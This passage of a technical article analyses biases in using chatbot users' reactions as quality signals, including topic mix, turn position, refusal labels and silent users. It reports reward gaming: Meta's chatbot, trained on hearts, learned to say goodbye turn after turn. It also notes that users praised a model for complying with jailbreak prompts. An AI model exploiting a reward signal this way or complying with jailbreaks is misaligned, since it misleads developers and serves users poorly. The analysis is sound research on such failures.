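When code doesn't work, the user usually finds out within a minute and has to come back for a fix. A weak poem produces no error message, and bad legal advice may do its damage a year after the conversation ends. Suppose a competent reader would judge 20% of a chatbot's answers bad in both coding and law. If users notice and object to 90% of the bad coding answers but only 30% of the bad legal ones, the complaint rates will be 18% and 6%. A developer who measures quality by complaints will work on the coding answers, although the legal answers are bad just as often.

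Vague prompts also draw complaints about good answers. "Write me a cover letter" leaves out the job, the length and the tone, so even an excellent letter is likely to draw a reply like "shorter, and mention my nursing degree". Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that this is common. They took conversations in which a user had complained, and used a reward model to compare the chatbot's next response with the one that drew the complaint. In WildChat, the later response scored higher 74% of the time when the reward model's input included the complaint, but only 29% of the time when it contained the original request alone. In LMSYS-Chat-1M the figures were 58% and 25%. Many complaints therefore seem to have asked for something the original prompt hadn't specified. Another possible reason for the gap is that the later response is sometimes only a patch, such as one corrected line of code,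 which is a poor answer to the original request.

### Good and bad follow-ups by topic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, automatically classified a large sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations. Part of the study rated interactions as good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. The middle column below shows the ratios given in *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, Solveo's summary of the study. The last column converts them into percentages, excluding the unknowns.

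| Topic | Good follow-ups for each bad one | Good share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | over 7 | over 87% |
| All topics, July 2025 | over 4 | over 80% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 63% |

The differences are large enough to hide most differences between two versions of a chatbot. But they don't show how people react at equal quality, because ChatGPT may have been worse at making pictures than at discussing feelings. A user can also see at a glance that a picture is wrong, and the ratios don't separate this effect from the difference in quality.

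The results also depend on how the conversations are divided up. Self-expression came first among the topics, but when messages were grouped by intent, those that asked for information or advice ("Asking") did better than those that told ChatGPT to do something or merely expressed something ("Expressing"), according to Solveo.

The overall ratio rose from about 3 in late 2024 to over 4 in July 2025, or from 75% good follow-ups to just over 80%. The change in topics explains little of this rise, at least at this coarse level. Technical help, which has a low ratio, shrank from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% over roughly the same period. But moving 7% of the messages from a topic with 73% good follow-ups to topics with about 80% adds only half a percentage point. Multimedia also grew, which would have pushed the ratio down.

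All these figures are rough. The researchers checked their classifiers against people's judgments of 149 WildChat conversations, but Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the method, points out how little those people agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.46 on the topic and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. Random errors would make the topics look more alike than they are, while errors that depend on the topic could create a difference where none exists. For example, a classifier that mistakes pasted error messages for anger, as happened with the Google developers' logs, would make technical help look worse than it is.

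In the WildChat sample that Peng and colleagues classified, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1, whereas good follow-ups to ChatGPT outnumbered bad ones by 4 to 1. Better models and different users may explain some of the difference, but the ChatGPT classifier probably also counted follow-ups as good when users carried on contentedly without offering any praise. Ratios from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared, although it makes sense to compare topics within one study.

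### How the mix of topics can reverse a comparison

Take two invented systems, A and B. Mostly casual users talk to A and mostly programmers talk to B.

| | Positive reactions, casual chats | Positive reactions, coding chats | Casual share of traffic | Raw total | Total with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 20% | 80% | 52% | 40% |
| System B | 65% | 25% | 20% | 33% | 45% |

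A's raw rate of positive reactions is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%, and B's is 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 25 = 33%. A looks 19 points better, although B does better with both kinds of chat. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The gap follows the same formula as in the example of irritable users. A's true disadvantage is 5 points, the positive rate is 40 points higher for casual chats than for coding ones, and the casual share of A's chats is 0.6 higher than B's, so the gap is −5 + 40 × 0.6 = 19 points.

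Standardisation removes the second term by giving both systems the same mix of topics. If $r_t$ is a system's rate of positive reactions on topic $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that topic in a common mix, then

$$\text{standardised rate} = \sum_t w_t\, r_t, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1.$$

With half the weight on each topic, A gets 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40% and B gets 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 25 = 45%.

Here B leads by 5 points whatever the weights, because its lead is the same on both topics. Usually the weights matter. If B had 55% on casual chats and 35% on coding, it would still win by 45% to 40% on an even mix. But the two systems would tie with 75% casual chats, and A would win by 52% to 51% with 80%. Then neither system is better in general, and which one is better depends on whom the developer wants to serve. This is a good reason to publish the rates for each topic alongside the standardised total.

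The natural weights come from the mix in the product's own recent traffic. A developer without traffic could borrow a mix from published data such as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. That mix would be a poor guide for, say, an insurance company's internal assistant.

### Choosing the strata and checking their size

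A developer compares reactions within groups called strata. The developer should choose the strata before looking at the reactions, and assign each response to one using only what the user wrote before that response. Later messages can put a response in the wrong stratum. Thoughtful Technologist gave one of the ChatGPT study's classification prompts an invented conversation that was entirely about work but ended with a casual remark, and the classifier marked it as unrelated to work. A developer who classifies topics this way will count a programmer's "thanks!" as casual chat. This moves praise from coding to casual chat and makes the difference between the two topics look larger than it is.

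Each stratum needs a count of responses, a count of visible reactions, and the positive and negative shares. The counts should be per response rather than per conversation, because conversation length varies by topic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses WildChat, reports an average of 3.13 turns for tutoring conversations and 2.57 for personal writing. If a turn is one prompt and one response, the tutoring conversations contain about a third more follow-up messages (2.13 against 1.57) and, at the same complaint rate per message, would contain about a third more complaints.

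Standardising gives some chats much more weight than others. If systems A and B each had 1,000 chats, B's 200 casual chats would together count as much as its 800 coding chats. The standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 2.5 points, so the gap would be only just distinguishable from zero. If B had served only 20 casual chats, the standard error of its casual rate alone would be nearly 11 points, and half of that error would carry over into its standardised rate.

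*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* left out topics with fewer than 100 conversations. That minimum is sensible for describing a topic but low for comparing two systems. With 100 reactions and a complaint rate of 17%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 22% within a topic, a developer needs about 1,000 responses from each system on that topic.

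When a stratum is too thin, the developer can merge it with a similar one or shrink its rate towards the overall rate, as with users who have few reactions. They can also drop it and state how much of the traffic it made up. If one system served no coding chats at all, no weighting will show how it would have done, and the comparison has to stay within the topics that both served. (Assigning systems to users at random avoids most of this, because both systems then get roughly the same mix.)

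### What coarse topics leave uncorrected

The example of A and B assumes that the topic labels are right. If a classifier mislabels 20% of each topic as the other, half of A's "coding" stratum is really casual chat, and half of B's "casual" stratum is really coding. Standardising to an even mix then gives 49% for A and 36% for B. A still looks 13 points better when it is actually 5 points worse, so the correction has removed only about a quarter of the confounding. An error rate of 20% is plausible. With two equally common topics, two people who each independently mislabelled a fifth of the chats would reach a kappa of 0.36, not far below the 0.46 for topics in the ChatGPT study. Developers should check a sample of topic labels by hand before trusting any table that depends on them.

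Even a perfect topic label doesn't measure difficulty. "Coding" covers both a request for a ten-line script and a request to find a bug that appears only under heavy load. If experts choose system B because they have harder problems, B will draw more complaints even among coding requests, and standardising by topic won't correct for this.

One remedy is to rate the difficulty of each prompt. Peng and colleagues did this for another purpose, using gpt-oss-120b to rate instructions from 1 to 5 so that they could discard the extremes. But stratifying by difficulty as well as topic and intent takes a lot of data. Ten topics, five levels of difficulty and two kinds of intent make 100 cells, so 10,000 reactions would average only 100 per cell. A regression needs less data. The developer can add a constant for each topic and a slope for difficulty to the regression that has a term for each user.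 They must then assume that difficulty has the same effect in every topic, unless they add further terms.

Topic constants have the same drawback as user baselines: if the chatbot really is bad at multimedia, they hide the fact.

### Which prompts draw praise

Prompts also differ in how clear and demanding they are. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, including specificity, creativity and the need for technical accuracy. For each collection, they compared prompts whose responses drew praise, prompts whose responses drew complaints, and randomly chosen prompts, with about 1,000 in each group.

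| Collection | Prompts | Average of all seven | Specificity | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Random | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| | Drew complaints | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.166 |
| | Drew praise | 0.181 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| WildChat | Random | 0.314 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| | Drew complaints | 0.317 | 0.240 | 0.254 |
| | Drew praise | 0.331 | 0.168 | 0.546 |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts that drew praise or complaints scored below random ones, and those that drew praise scored lowest. Many of the prompts that drew praise were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model for complying. The prompts that drew complaints were less specific than average, which fits the idea that vague prompts invite objections. There was no such difference in WildChat.

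WildChat's praised prompts scored highest, but their lead comes from creativity. On the other six qualities they averaged 0.295, against 0.327 for random prompts, and they were less specific than random prompts and called for less technical accuracy. These scores don't fit well with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that users may have been praising good responses to concrete, challenging requests. WildChat's users seem to have praised creative work disproportionately, which is a difference between topics.

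The labels used to form these groups are unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested their labeller on conversations they had fully labelled by hand, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise, and only 30% of those it marked as complaints were complaints. Random mistakes would make the groups look more alike, so the true differences may be larger. But if the labeller mistakes messages like "ooh, now give the dragon a sister" for praise, it would exaggerate the figure for creativity.

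A developer who trains a chatbot on praised responses gets an unusual set of prompts, even if every response deserved its praise. The chatbot then learns a lot about stories and little about tax or databases. The developer can reduce the problem by sampling praised responses to match the mix of topics in overall traffic, and by pairing them with disliked responses on the same topic.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to favour praised responses and avoid those that drew complaints. On WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral's score barely changed with LMSYS-Chat-1M feedback (from −19.0 to −18.8) but rose to 11.7 with WildChat feedback. Both models did better with WildChat's feedback, perhaps partly because of its prompts. But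 its responses also came from stronger chatbots, and WildBench's questions come from the same source as WildChat.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of prompt choice. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to prompts that had drawn complaints and to random prompts, then trained models on each set. Models trained on the random-prompt set scored slightly higher on WildBench in all four comparisons, although only one of the differences was statistically significant.

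### When users complain about a correct refusal

Stratifying by topic would also miss the most damaging bias in the work of Peng and colleagues. Before labelling, they heavily filtered the newer WildChat release. They kept only English and Chinese, and removed very short prompts and responses and any prompts that needed images, tools or outside documents. They then used gpt-oss-120b to sort the users' replies into the five levels of satisfaction.

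When a user's reply was unclear, the instructions let the labeller judge the response itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Such a label reflects the labeller's opinion of the response rather than the user's reaction. It may also vary with the topic, since a language model can judge a short factual answer more easily than a long program.

The team then relabelled a neutral reply as positive if it came within two turns of a positive reply and was close to it in meaning. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They checked 20 cases by hand, and 90% supported the idea. The relabelling presumably favours topics where people stay on one subject and occasionally say thanks.

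Next, gpt-oss-120b checked whether each complaint followed a refusal to answer and, if so, whether the request was harmful. The team let complaints about refusals of harmless requests stand, because those users had a fair grievance. They treated complaints about refusals of harmful requests as errors and corrected those labels, about 572 in all. They then discarded the remaining neutral replies.

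The reward model trained without this correction scored refusals lower in general. Its accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by at most one point, so a developer who checked only those topics would have missed the problem.

Just 0.3% of the labels could have this effect because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that they made up fewer than 1% of WildChat responses. At that rate, the full set of 186,000 labels would include at most 1,860 refusals, so 572 wrong ones would be at least 30% of the refusal examples the reward model learned from. This is only an estimate, because the filtering may have changed the rate. The rarity of refusals also explains how Liu and colleagues could find that they were no more common among responses that drew complaints than among others. Complaints about correct refusals can be a small share of all complaints and still make up much of the evidence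 about refusing.

To fix this, the developer should put all harmful requests in one stratum, whether or not the model refused them, and compare refusals with answers inside it. A stratum of refusals alone would mix justified and unjustified ones, and complaints mean opposite things in the two cases.

The corrected reward model did worse on harmless prompts, scoring a refusal above a helpful answer on 28% of them, against 3% for the uncorrected model. If every prompt counts equally, the uncorrected model would be more accurate wherever fewer than 29% of requests call for a refusal, which is true of nearly any product. Most developers would still choose the corrected model, because helping with a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. Standardised accuracy doesn't account for this difference in damage, so the developer has to decide how much each kind of mistake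 matters.

### Scores that compare different prompts

A reward model trained on single reactions can also learn the topic effect directly. Peng and colleagues numbered their four remaining levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and trained the model to predict the level $y$ from the conversation, the prompt and the response. The score is the expected level:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

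If coding prompts draw more complaints whatever the answer, the model will predict better by giving coding answers lower scores.

The team wanted scores that are comparable across prompts, so that a developer could set one threshold for unacceptable responses. They tested this on 948 WildChat responses by measuring how often a response with a positive reaction scored above one with a negative reaction, even when the two came from different conversations. Their model did much better than conventional reward models. But knowing the topic helps on this test. With system A's reaction rates and equal numbers of casual and coding chats, a scorer that ranked every casual chat above every coding chat, and guessed within each topic, would be right 71% of the time without reading the responses. Running the test within each topic would remove most of this advantage.

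Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the effect of the topic entirely, and the model of Peng and colleagues also did well on this kind of comparison. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of such pairs, their larger model scored 69.7%, while the best of the eight conventional models scored 62.8%. So it had learned something about responses as well as about topics. When they used their reward model's scores to train a chatbot, they generated several responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Any penalty for the topic applies to both responses in a pair and cancels. But if a developer used one score threshold for every prompt, the penalty would remain, and the threshold would reject more coding answers than poems of the same quality.

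## Allowing for the point in the conversation

Two equally good responses to the same kind of request can draw different reactions if one comes early in a conversation and the other late. By the later turns, some users have left, and those who remain may still be annoyed about an earlier mistake. People who are about to leave are more likely to say thanks. In a long conversation, a complaint may also be about a response from several turns back.

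### Later turns come from the users who stayed

Few conversations last long. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 24.3% of a company's customer-service chats had only one user message. The median was three messages, and about one chat in twenty reached ten.

The users who stay in a conversation may be happier or unhappier than those who left. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), which tests emotional support on simulated users, those who quit early mostly did so because the support wasn't helping, so the support had served the remaining users better. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. Simple requests typically took one or two turns, while conversations in which the student had to correct ChatGPT ran far longer. *DEUS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) offers a model that allows for both patterns. Each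 user starts with an amount of patience that depends on the task, every turn uses some of it, and the user leaves when the task is done or the patience runs out.

Complaints can rise with the turn number simply because conversations about hard tasks last longer. Suppose half of all conversations involve easy tasks, where users complain about 10% of responses, and the other half involve hard tasks, where they complain about 40%. After each response, 20% of the easy conversations and 80% of the hard ones continue. The overall complaint rate is then 25% after the first response, 34% after the second and 38% after the third, although the rate within each group stays the same.

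The task can also get harder. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) followed the same conversations, all with at least five user messages, from the first message to the fifth, so that differences between turns could not come from a changing set of conversations. In a commercial collection, users had mentioned every kind of requirement they would raise, such as a budget or a deadline, by the first message in only 15.7% of conversations and by the fifth in 71.1%. Late responses therefore have more requirements to meet, and anyone judging their quality needs to read the earlier messages too.

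### Feedback by turn in two collections

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. The second user message is the reaction to the chatbot's first response. The table shows how many messages at each position contained feedback, positive or negative.

| User message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
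| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The second number in each cell is how many messages Liu and colleagues labelled at that position. These add up to 148 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 179 for WildChat, but they report totals of 227 and 206. Their totals are meant to cover all user messages, including opening ones, which can't contain feedback. Adding one opening message per conversation gives 222 and 213, which is close but still doesn't match. The percentages above don't depend on the totals.

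There is a larger discrepancy in how common feedback is overall. The table implies that 17% of the messages contained no feedback. Liu and colleagues also used these conversations to test labelling models, and the scores from one of the tests are consistent with each other only if the figure was about 77%. The LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations were also unusual because they came from a set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often users give feedback.

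The rise in LMSYS-Chat-1M is more credible. Feedback appeared in 58% of second messages and 85% of later ones (63 of 74), a gap too large to put down to chance. Choosing conversations that contain feedback can't easily explain the rise either. Of the 74 conversations, 42 ended with the second message, so any feedback in them had to be in that message, and the selection should have raised the second-message figure most. In WildChat the share rose only from 88% to 93%, which could be chance.

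The table can't show why feedback rose. Only 32 of the 74 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations had a third user message, and these may have been the difficult ones from the start. In WildChat, the 86 late messages came from at most 29 conversations, so a few long ones could account for much of the last row.

### Frustration that carries over

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied something close to carried-over frustration in 98,007 conversations from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats. When an answer made a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of user replies asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations, but the link between one reply and the next became much weaker when they separated lasting differences between conversations from the order of the replies. Most of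 the clustering therefore seems to come from conversations that are contentious throughout, perhaps because of a hard topic or a sceptical user, and less of it from one bad exchange making the next one worse.

Some people react in the opposite direction. Ammari and colleagues found that students often became more polite after an error. One student, whose quiz question ChatGPT kept getting wrong, ended up reassuring it that "there is no issue tho". A labeller who read only that message would probably conclude that the response was fine.

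To allow for carry-over, a developer can include the previous reaction in the regression:

$$r_{ck} = \alpha + \beta q_{ck} + \delta r_{c,k-1} + \tau_k + \varepsilon_{ck}.$$

Here $r_{ck}$ is the reaction to the $k$-th response in conversation $c$, $q_{ck}$ is the quality of that response, $\delta$ measures the carry-over, and $\tau_k$ is a constant for each turn number. As before, the chatbot's version can stand in for quality. The response can't have caused the previous reaction, so including that reaction doesn't remove any of the effect the developer wants to measure. First responses have no previous reaction and need a separate analysis.

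Biswas and Lin warn that adding a constant for each conversation as well biases the results when conversations are short. The constant is estimated from the same few reactions, so one very negative reaction lowers the conversation's average and makes the others look good by comparison. With $n$ reactions per conversation and no true carry-over, the estimate of $\delta$ is about $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.33 for four reactions. A safer approach is to run the regression once with the previous reaction and once with the conversation constant, and check whether the effect of quality changes much.

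### Thanks and goodbyes

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, counted polite words in English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M after removing conversations that looked automated. Users typically said thank you in their last message. Thanks became more common from the first user message to the second and again by the fourth, then levelled off.

Goodbyes follow a similar pattern in companion-like chats. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of these chats and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in over half of the longest ones.

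A user's thanks at the end of a conversation may well be sincere, but they may be for the whole conversation. If the last response only added a missing comma to a letter, it gets a positive label that is mostly due to the earlier drafts.

### How Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye"

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a developer trains on such labels. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of responses. A heart isn't a next-turn reaction, because the user sends no message, but it produces the same kind of implicit label. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

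The team built a training set of a million responses, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They oversampled responses with hearts so that these made up 10% of the set. They then trained a small Llama model on it to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. On later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. The team also used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live tests.

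They then trained three versions of a larger Llama chatbot using this reward model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety and were trained on data from expert annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each training prompt, the chatbot generated four responses and learned from the highest-scoring one. The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

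| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is clearly real. The 9.7% increase is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send several.

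Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear. At a weight of 0.1, the share of responses with "bye" had already almost tripled, though Han and colleagues report no visible exploitation of the reward at that weight.

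In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users often give a heart as a closing note. Because the end of a conversation prompts both goodbyes and hearts, the two would be correlated even if users didn't care about the word. Suppose a tenth of all responses close a conversation, and users give hearts to 0.2% of those and 0.09% of the rest, whatever the wording. The overall rate is then about 0.1%. If the chatbot says "bye" only in closing responses, messages with "bye" get hearts at about twice the average rate, even though the word has no effect.

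The extra goodbyes can explain little of the 28% rise. They made up about 2% of responses, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, hearts would have risen by only about 2%. The warmer tone the team observed is a more likely cause. Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the published rate is per response. If users gave the same number of hearts per conversation but conversations became 22% shorter, hearts per response would rise by 28%. Such a test should also count hearts per user.

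Comparing several responses to the same prompt removes the effect of the topic, but it doesn't solve this problem. Although all four candidates come at the same point in the conversation, one that says goodbye looks like the end of a conversation, and the reward model has learned to score such text higher.

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from single labelled responses instead of pairs. They took pairs that annotators had ranked, kept one response from each at random, and labelled it good or bad according to its rank. Accuracy fell by only about 3% compared with training on full pairs. This result is encouraging, but the random choice made good and bad labels equally common at every point in the conversation. Real hearts lack this balance, so the experiment doesn't test for a position effect.

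To stop the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest a rule for future work: let hearts influence training only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. This would probably prevent the worst cases, such as answering a greeting with a farewell. But when a user writes gibberish, perhaps no response scores high on helpfulness, so the rule might leave nothing to choose from. It might also do little about the missing follow-up questions, since an answer can be helpful without one, and some users may prefer it that way. The reward model would still favour goodbyes among the responses that pass.

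Correcting the labels seems better. The user's latest message comes before the chatbot's response, so the developer can group responses by whether that message says thanks or goodbye, then compare hearts within each group. If "bye" in a response no longer predicts hearts within either group, the original link came from the point in the conversation. The developer can then give closing messages an offset in the reward model, as with users.

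### Which response a complaint is about

A user may get a formula in the second response, paste it into a spreadsheet, talk about charts for a while, and discover after the sixth response that the formula is wrong. If each reaction is assigned to the response just before it, "The total is still off" counts against the advice about charts. This rule is a reasonable default, but Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, rightly call it an "inductive bias" rather than a claim about what caused the reaction. They used it to train customer-service agents with simulated users, and shifting the reactions by one turn removed the benefit. That suggests the rule was mostly right for their simulated users, who may be more orderly than real ones.

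Ratings of whole conversations can't show which response left the user dissatisfied, as Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*.

The labeller should record what each reaction refers to: the latest response, a particular earlier one, or the conversation as a whole. To do this, it needs the full conversation with the responses numbered. A labeller that sees only one request, one response and one reply will attribute any complaint to that response. When a complaint concerns an earlier response, that response should get the bad label, and the latest response should get no label rather than a good one. Any responses in between that repeated the mistake should also get a bad label. Two people should label a sample of long conversations to check how often complaints refer to earlier responses and whether the labeller identifies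 the right ones.

### Plotting and comparing reactions by turn

Before correcting anything, a developer should plot praise and complaints twice, once by turn number and once by distance from the end of the conversation, because a pattern visible in one plot can be missing from the other. Suppose half of the remaining conversations end at each turn, and 10% of users say thanks in their last message but nobody does earlier. Praise is then a flat 5% when plotted by turn number, but when plotted from the end it is 10% in the last message and zero everywhere else.

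A message's distance from the end of the conversation is useful in a plot but shouldn't go into a regression. Nobody knows it when the chatbot responds, and the response may affect whether the conversation ends. Suppose version A solves 60% of requests in its first response and version B solves 30%. Users whose problem is solved say thanks and leave, and all the others complain and continue, so A gets 30 percentage points more praise. But if the developer adjusts for distance from the end, the whole difference disappears, because both versions get 100% praise in last messages and none in the others.

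The turn number is safer because it is known before the response. Biswas and Lin group turns as 1, 2, 3, 4–5, 6–10 and 11 or more, which keeps the early turns separate and gives the later groups enough data. Analysts can then compare versions within each group.

Even at the same turn, the users may differ between versions. If version A quickly solves the easy requests, mostly hard ones will remain by its third turn, and it may draw more complaints there than version B. Zhao, Wen and colleagues compared reactions at the same turn across several attempts at one task, but they warn that late turns can still represent different stages of the work. With random assignment, only the first response goes to comparable users under both versions, so it gives the cleanest comparison.

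For later turns, a developer can compare both versions' next responses more fairly by giving them the same earlier conversation. Wang, Guo and colleagues do this, but the real user never sees the new responses, so a language model has to estimate how satisfied that user would have been. The model's estimates are rough: their correlation with users' own ratings of 6,474 responses was only 0.36.

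## Handling missing reactions and users who leave in silence

The corrections for users, topics and turns apply only to visible reactions, and most responses draw none. The user closes the window or sends an unrelated request. If satisfied and dissatisfied users did this equally often, the developer could ignore the silent cases and lose only sample size. But usually one group stays silent more often than the other, and the developer can't tell which from the logs.

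### Why silence is ambiguous

A user who asked for a spreadsheet formula and never wrote back may have finished the job with it, given up, taken a phone call, or moved to another chatbot. The log looks the same in all four cases. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) lists similar reasons for abandoning a web search: satisfaction, dissatisfaction, interruption, and searching without a particular aim.

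Asking users for ratings only partly solves this problem. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon asked users at the end of a conversation how much they would like to speak with the chatbot again. Shalyminov reports that fewer than half of the conversations received a rating, because the other users quit without giving one. If bored users were more likely to quit abruptly, the average rating was too high.

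In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) had Alexa ask "Did I answer your question?" after a small random share of requests. In a sample of 7,447 such exchanges, about 35% of users gave neither a yes nor a no, and silence was the most common response among them. The team used only the clear answers. Human annotators judged that most of the silent users had been satisfied. But Alexa couldn't ask people who interrupted it or told it to stop, and those people were often dissatisfied. The silent users therefore came from a group that already excluded many of the most dissatisfied users.

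A new request is ambiguous too. Saito and colleagues describe a user who replied to an explanation of a search function with only a line of code. When GPT-5.1 was also given the chatbot's response, it classified the user's message as dissatisfied, apparently because the message didn't fit the response, but the user had reported no dissatisfaction.

### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies had this problem long before chatbots did. They counted a search without a click as a failure until results pages began to show information such as the weather or an exchange rate directly. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) gave the name "good abandonment" to searches where the results page itself met the user's need.

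Li and colleagues sampled Google searches that the user had followed with no click and no further search for 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page could have answered between 19% of these searches (on Japanese PCs) and 55% (on American phones). These shares are upper bounds, because the real page may not have contained the answer. Among the searches that an ideal page could have answered, the real page had at least a possible answer for 56% on PCs and 70% on phones. Very roughly, the results page may have answered 14% of all abandoned PC searches and 32% of all abandoned phone searches.

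Good abandonment is probably more common in chat, where the answer is already on the screen and the user has nothing to click. The nearest recent evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, which now shows AI-written answers. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed whole search sessions, including screen recordings. They rated 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches as successful, and 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions, so these aren't rates for all traffic. The judges also inferred success from users' behaviour and didn't ask the users themselves.

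The team then trained a model to tell good abandonment from bad, using the time spent on the page, scrolling, and whether the user reworded the search. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68% for abandoned searches, compared with 45% for an older rule and 50% for guessing. Behaviour on the page therefore gives some evidence of whether silent users were satisfied, but the model still errs on about a third of cases. Developers who store only the text of conversations don't have this evidence.

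### What 196 reactions reveal about 1,000 responses

Suppose a competent reader would judge 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 responses good and the rest bad. Users praise 10% of the good responses and complain about 2%. They praise 1% of the bad responses and complain about 30%.

| | Responses | Praise | Complaints | No visible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 60 | 12 | 528 |
| Bad | 400 | 4 | 120 | 276 |
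| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 132 | 804 |

The developer sees only 64 positive reactions and 132 complaints. Of these 196 reactions, 33% are positive, although 60% of the responses are good. This gap comes almost entirely from selection bias, since bad responses are more than twice as likely as good ones to draw a reaction (31% against 12%).

If the visible labels are correct, the developer can work out a range for the share of good responses without assuming anything about the 804 silent users. The share is 64/1,000 = 6.4% if all of them received bad responses, and (64 + 804)/1,000 = 86.8% if all of them received good ones. Collecting more data with the same rates won't narrow this range.

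If the developer assumes that between half and four-fifths of the silent users received a good response, the range narrows to between 46.6% and 70.7%. Stating that assumption next to the result lets readers disagree with it, which they can't do when the developer just drops the silent users. Dropping them amounts to assuming that exactly 33% of them received a good response, when the true figure here is 66%.

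Silent churn can also make a chatbot appear to improve. Suppose a competitor launches a free service, and half the users who would have complained now switch to it instead. The chatbot's responses are as good as before, but complaints fall from 132 to 66, and the positive share of visible reactions rises from 33% to 49%.

### Weighting reactions by how likely they were

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for selection by giving more weight to reactions of a kind that rarely becomes visible. If a user reacts to a tenth of the poems they receive, each visible reaction to a poem stands for ten. The estimated share of positive reactions is

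$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i\, g_i}{e_i}, \qquad e_i = P(s_i = 1 \mid u_i, x_i, k_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if response $i$ drew a visible reaction and 0 otherwise, and $g_i$ is 1 for a positive reaction and 0 for a negative one. The reaction propensity $e_i$ depends on the user $u_i$, the prompt $x_i$ and the turn number $k_i$. (It isn't the same as the user baseline, which describes how positive someone's reactions are.)

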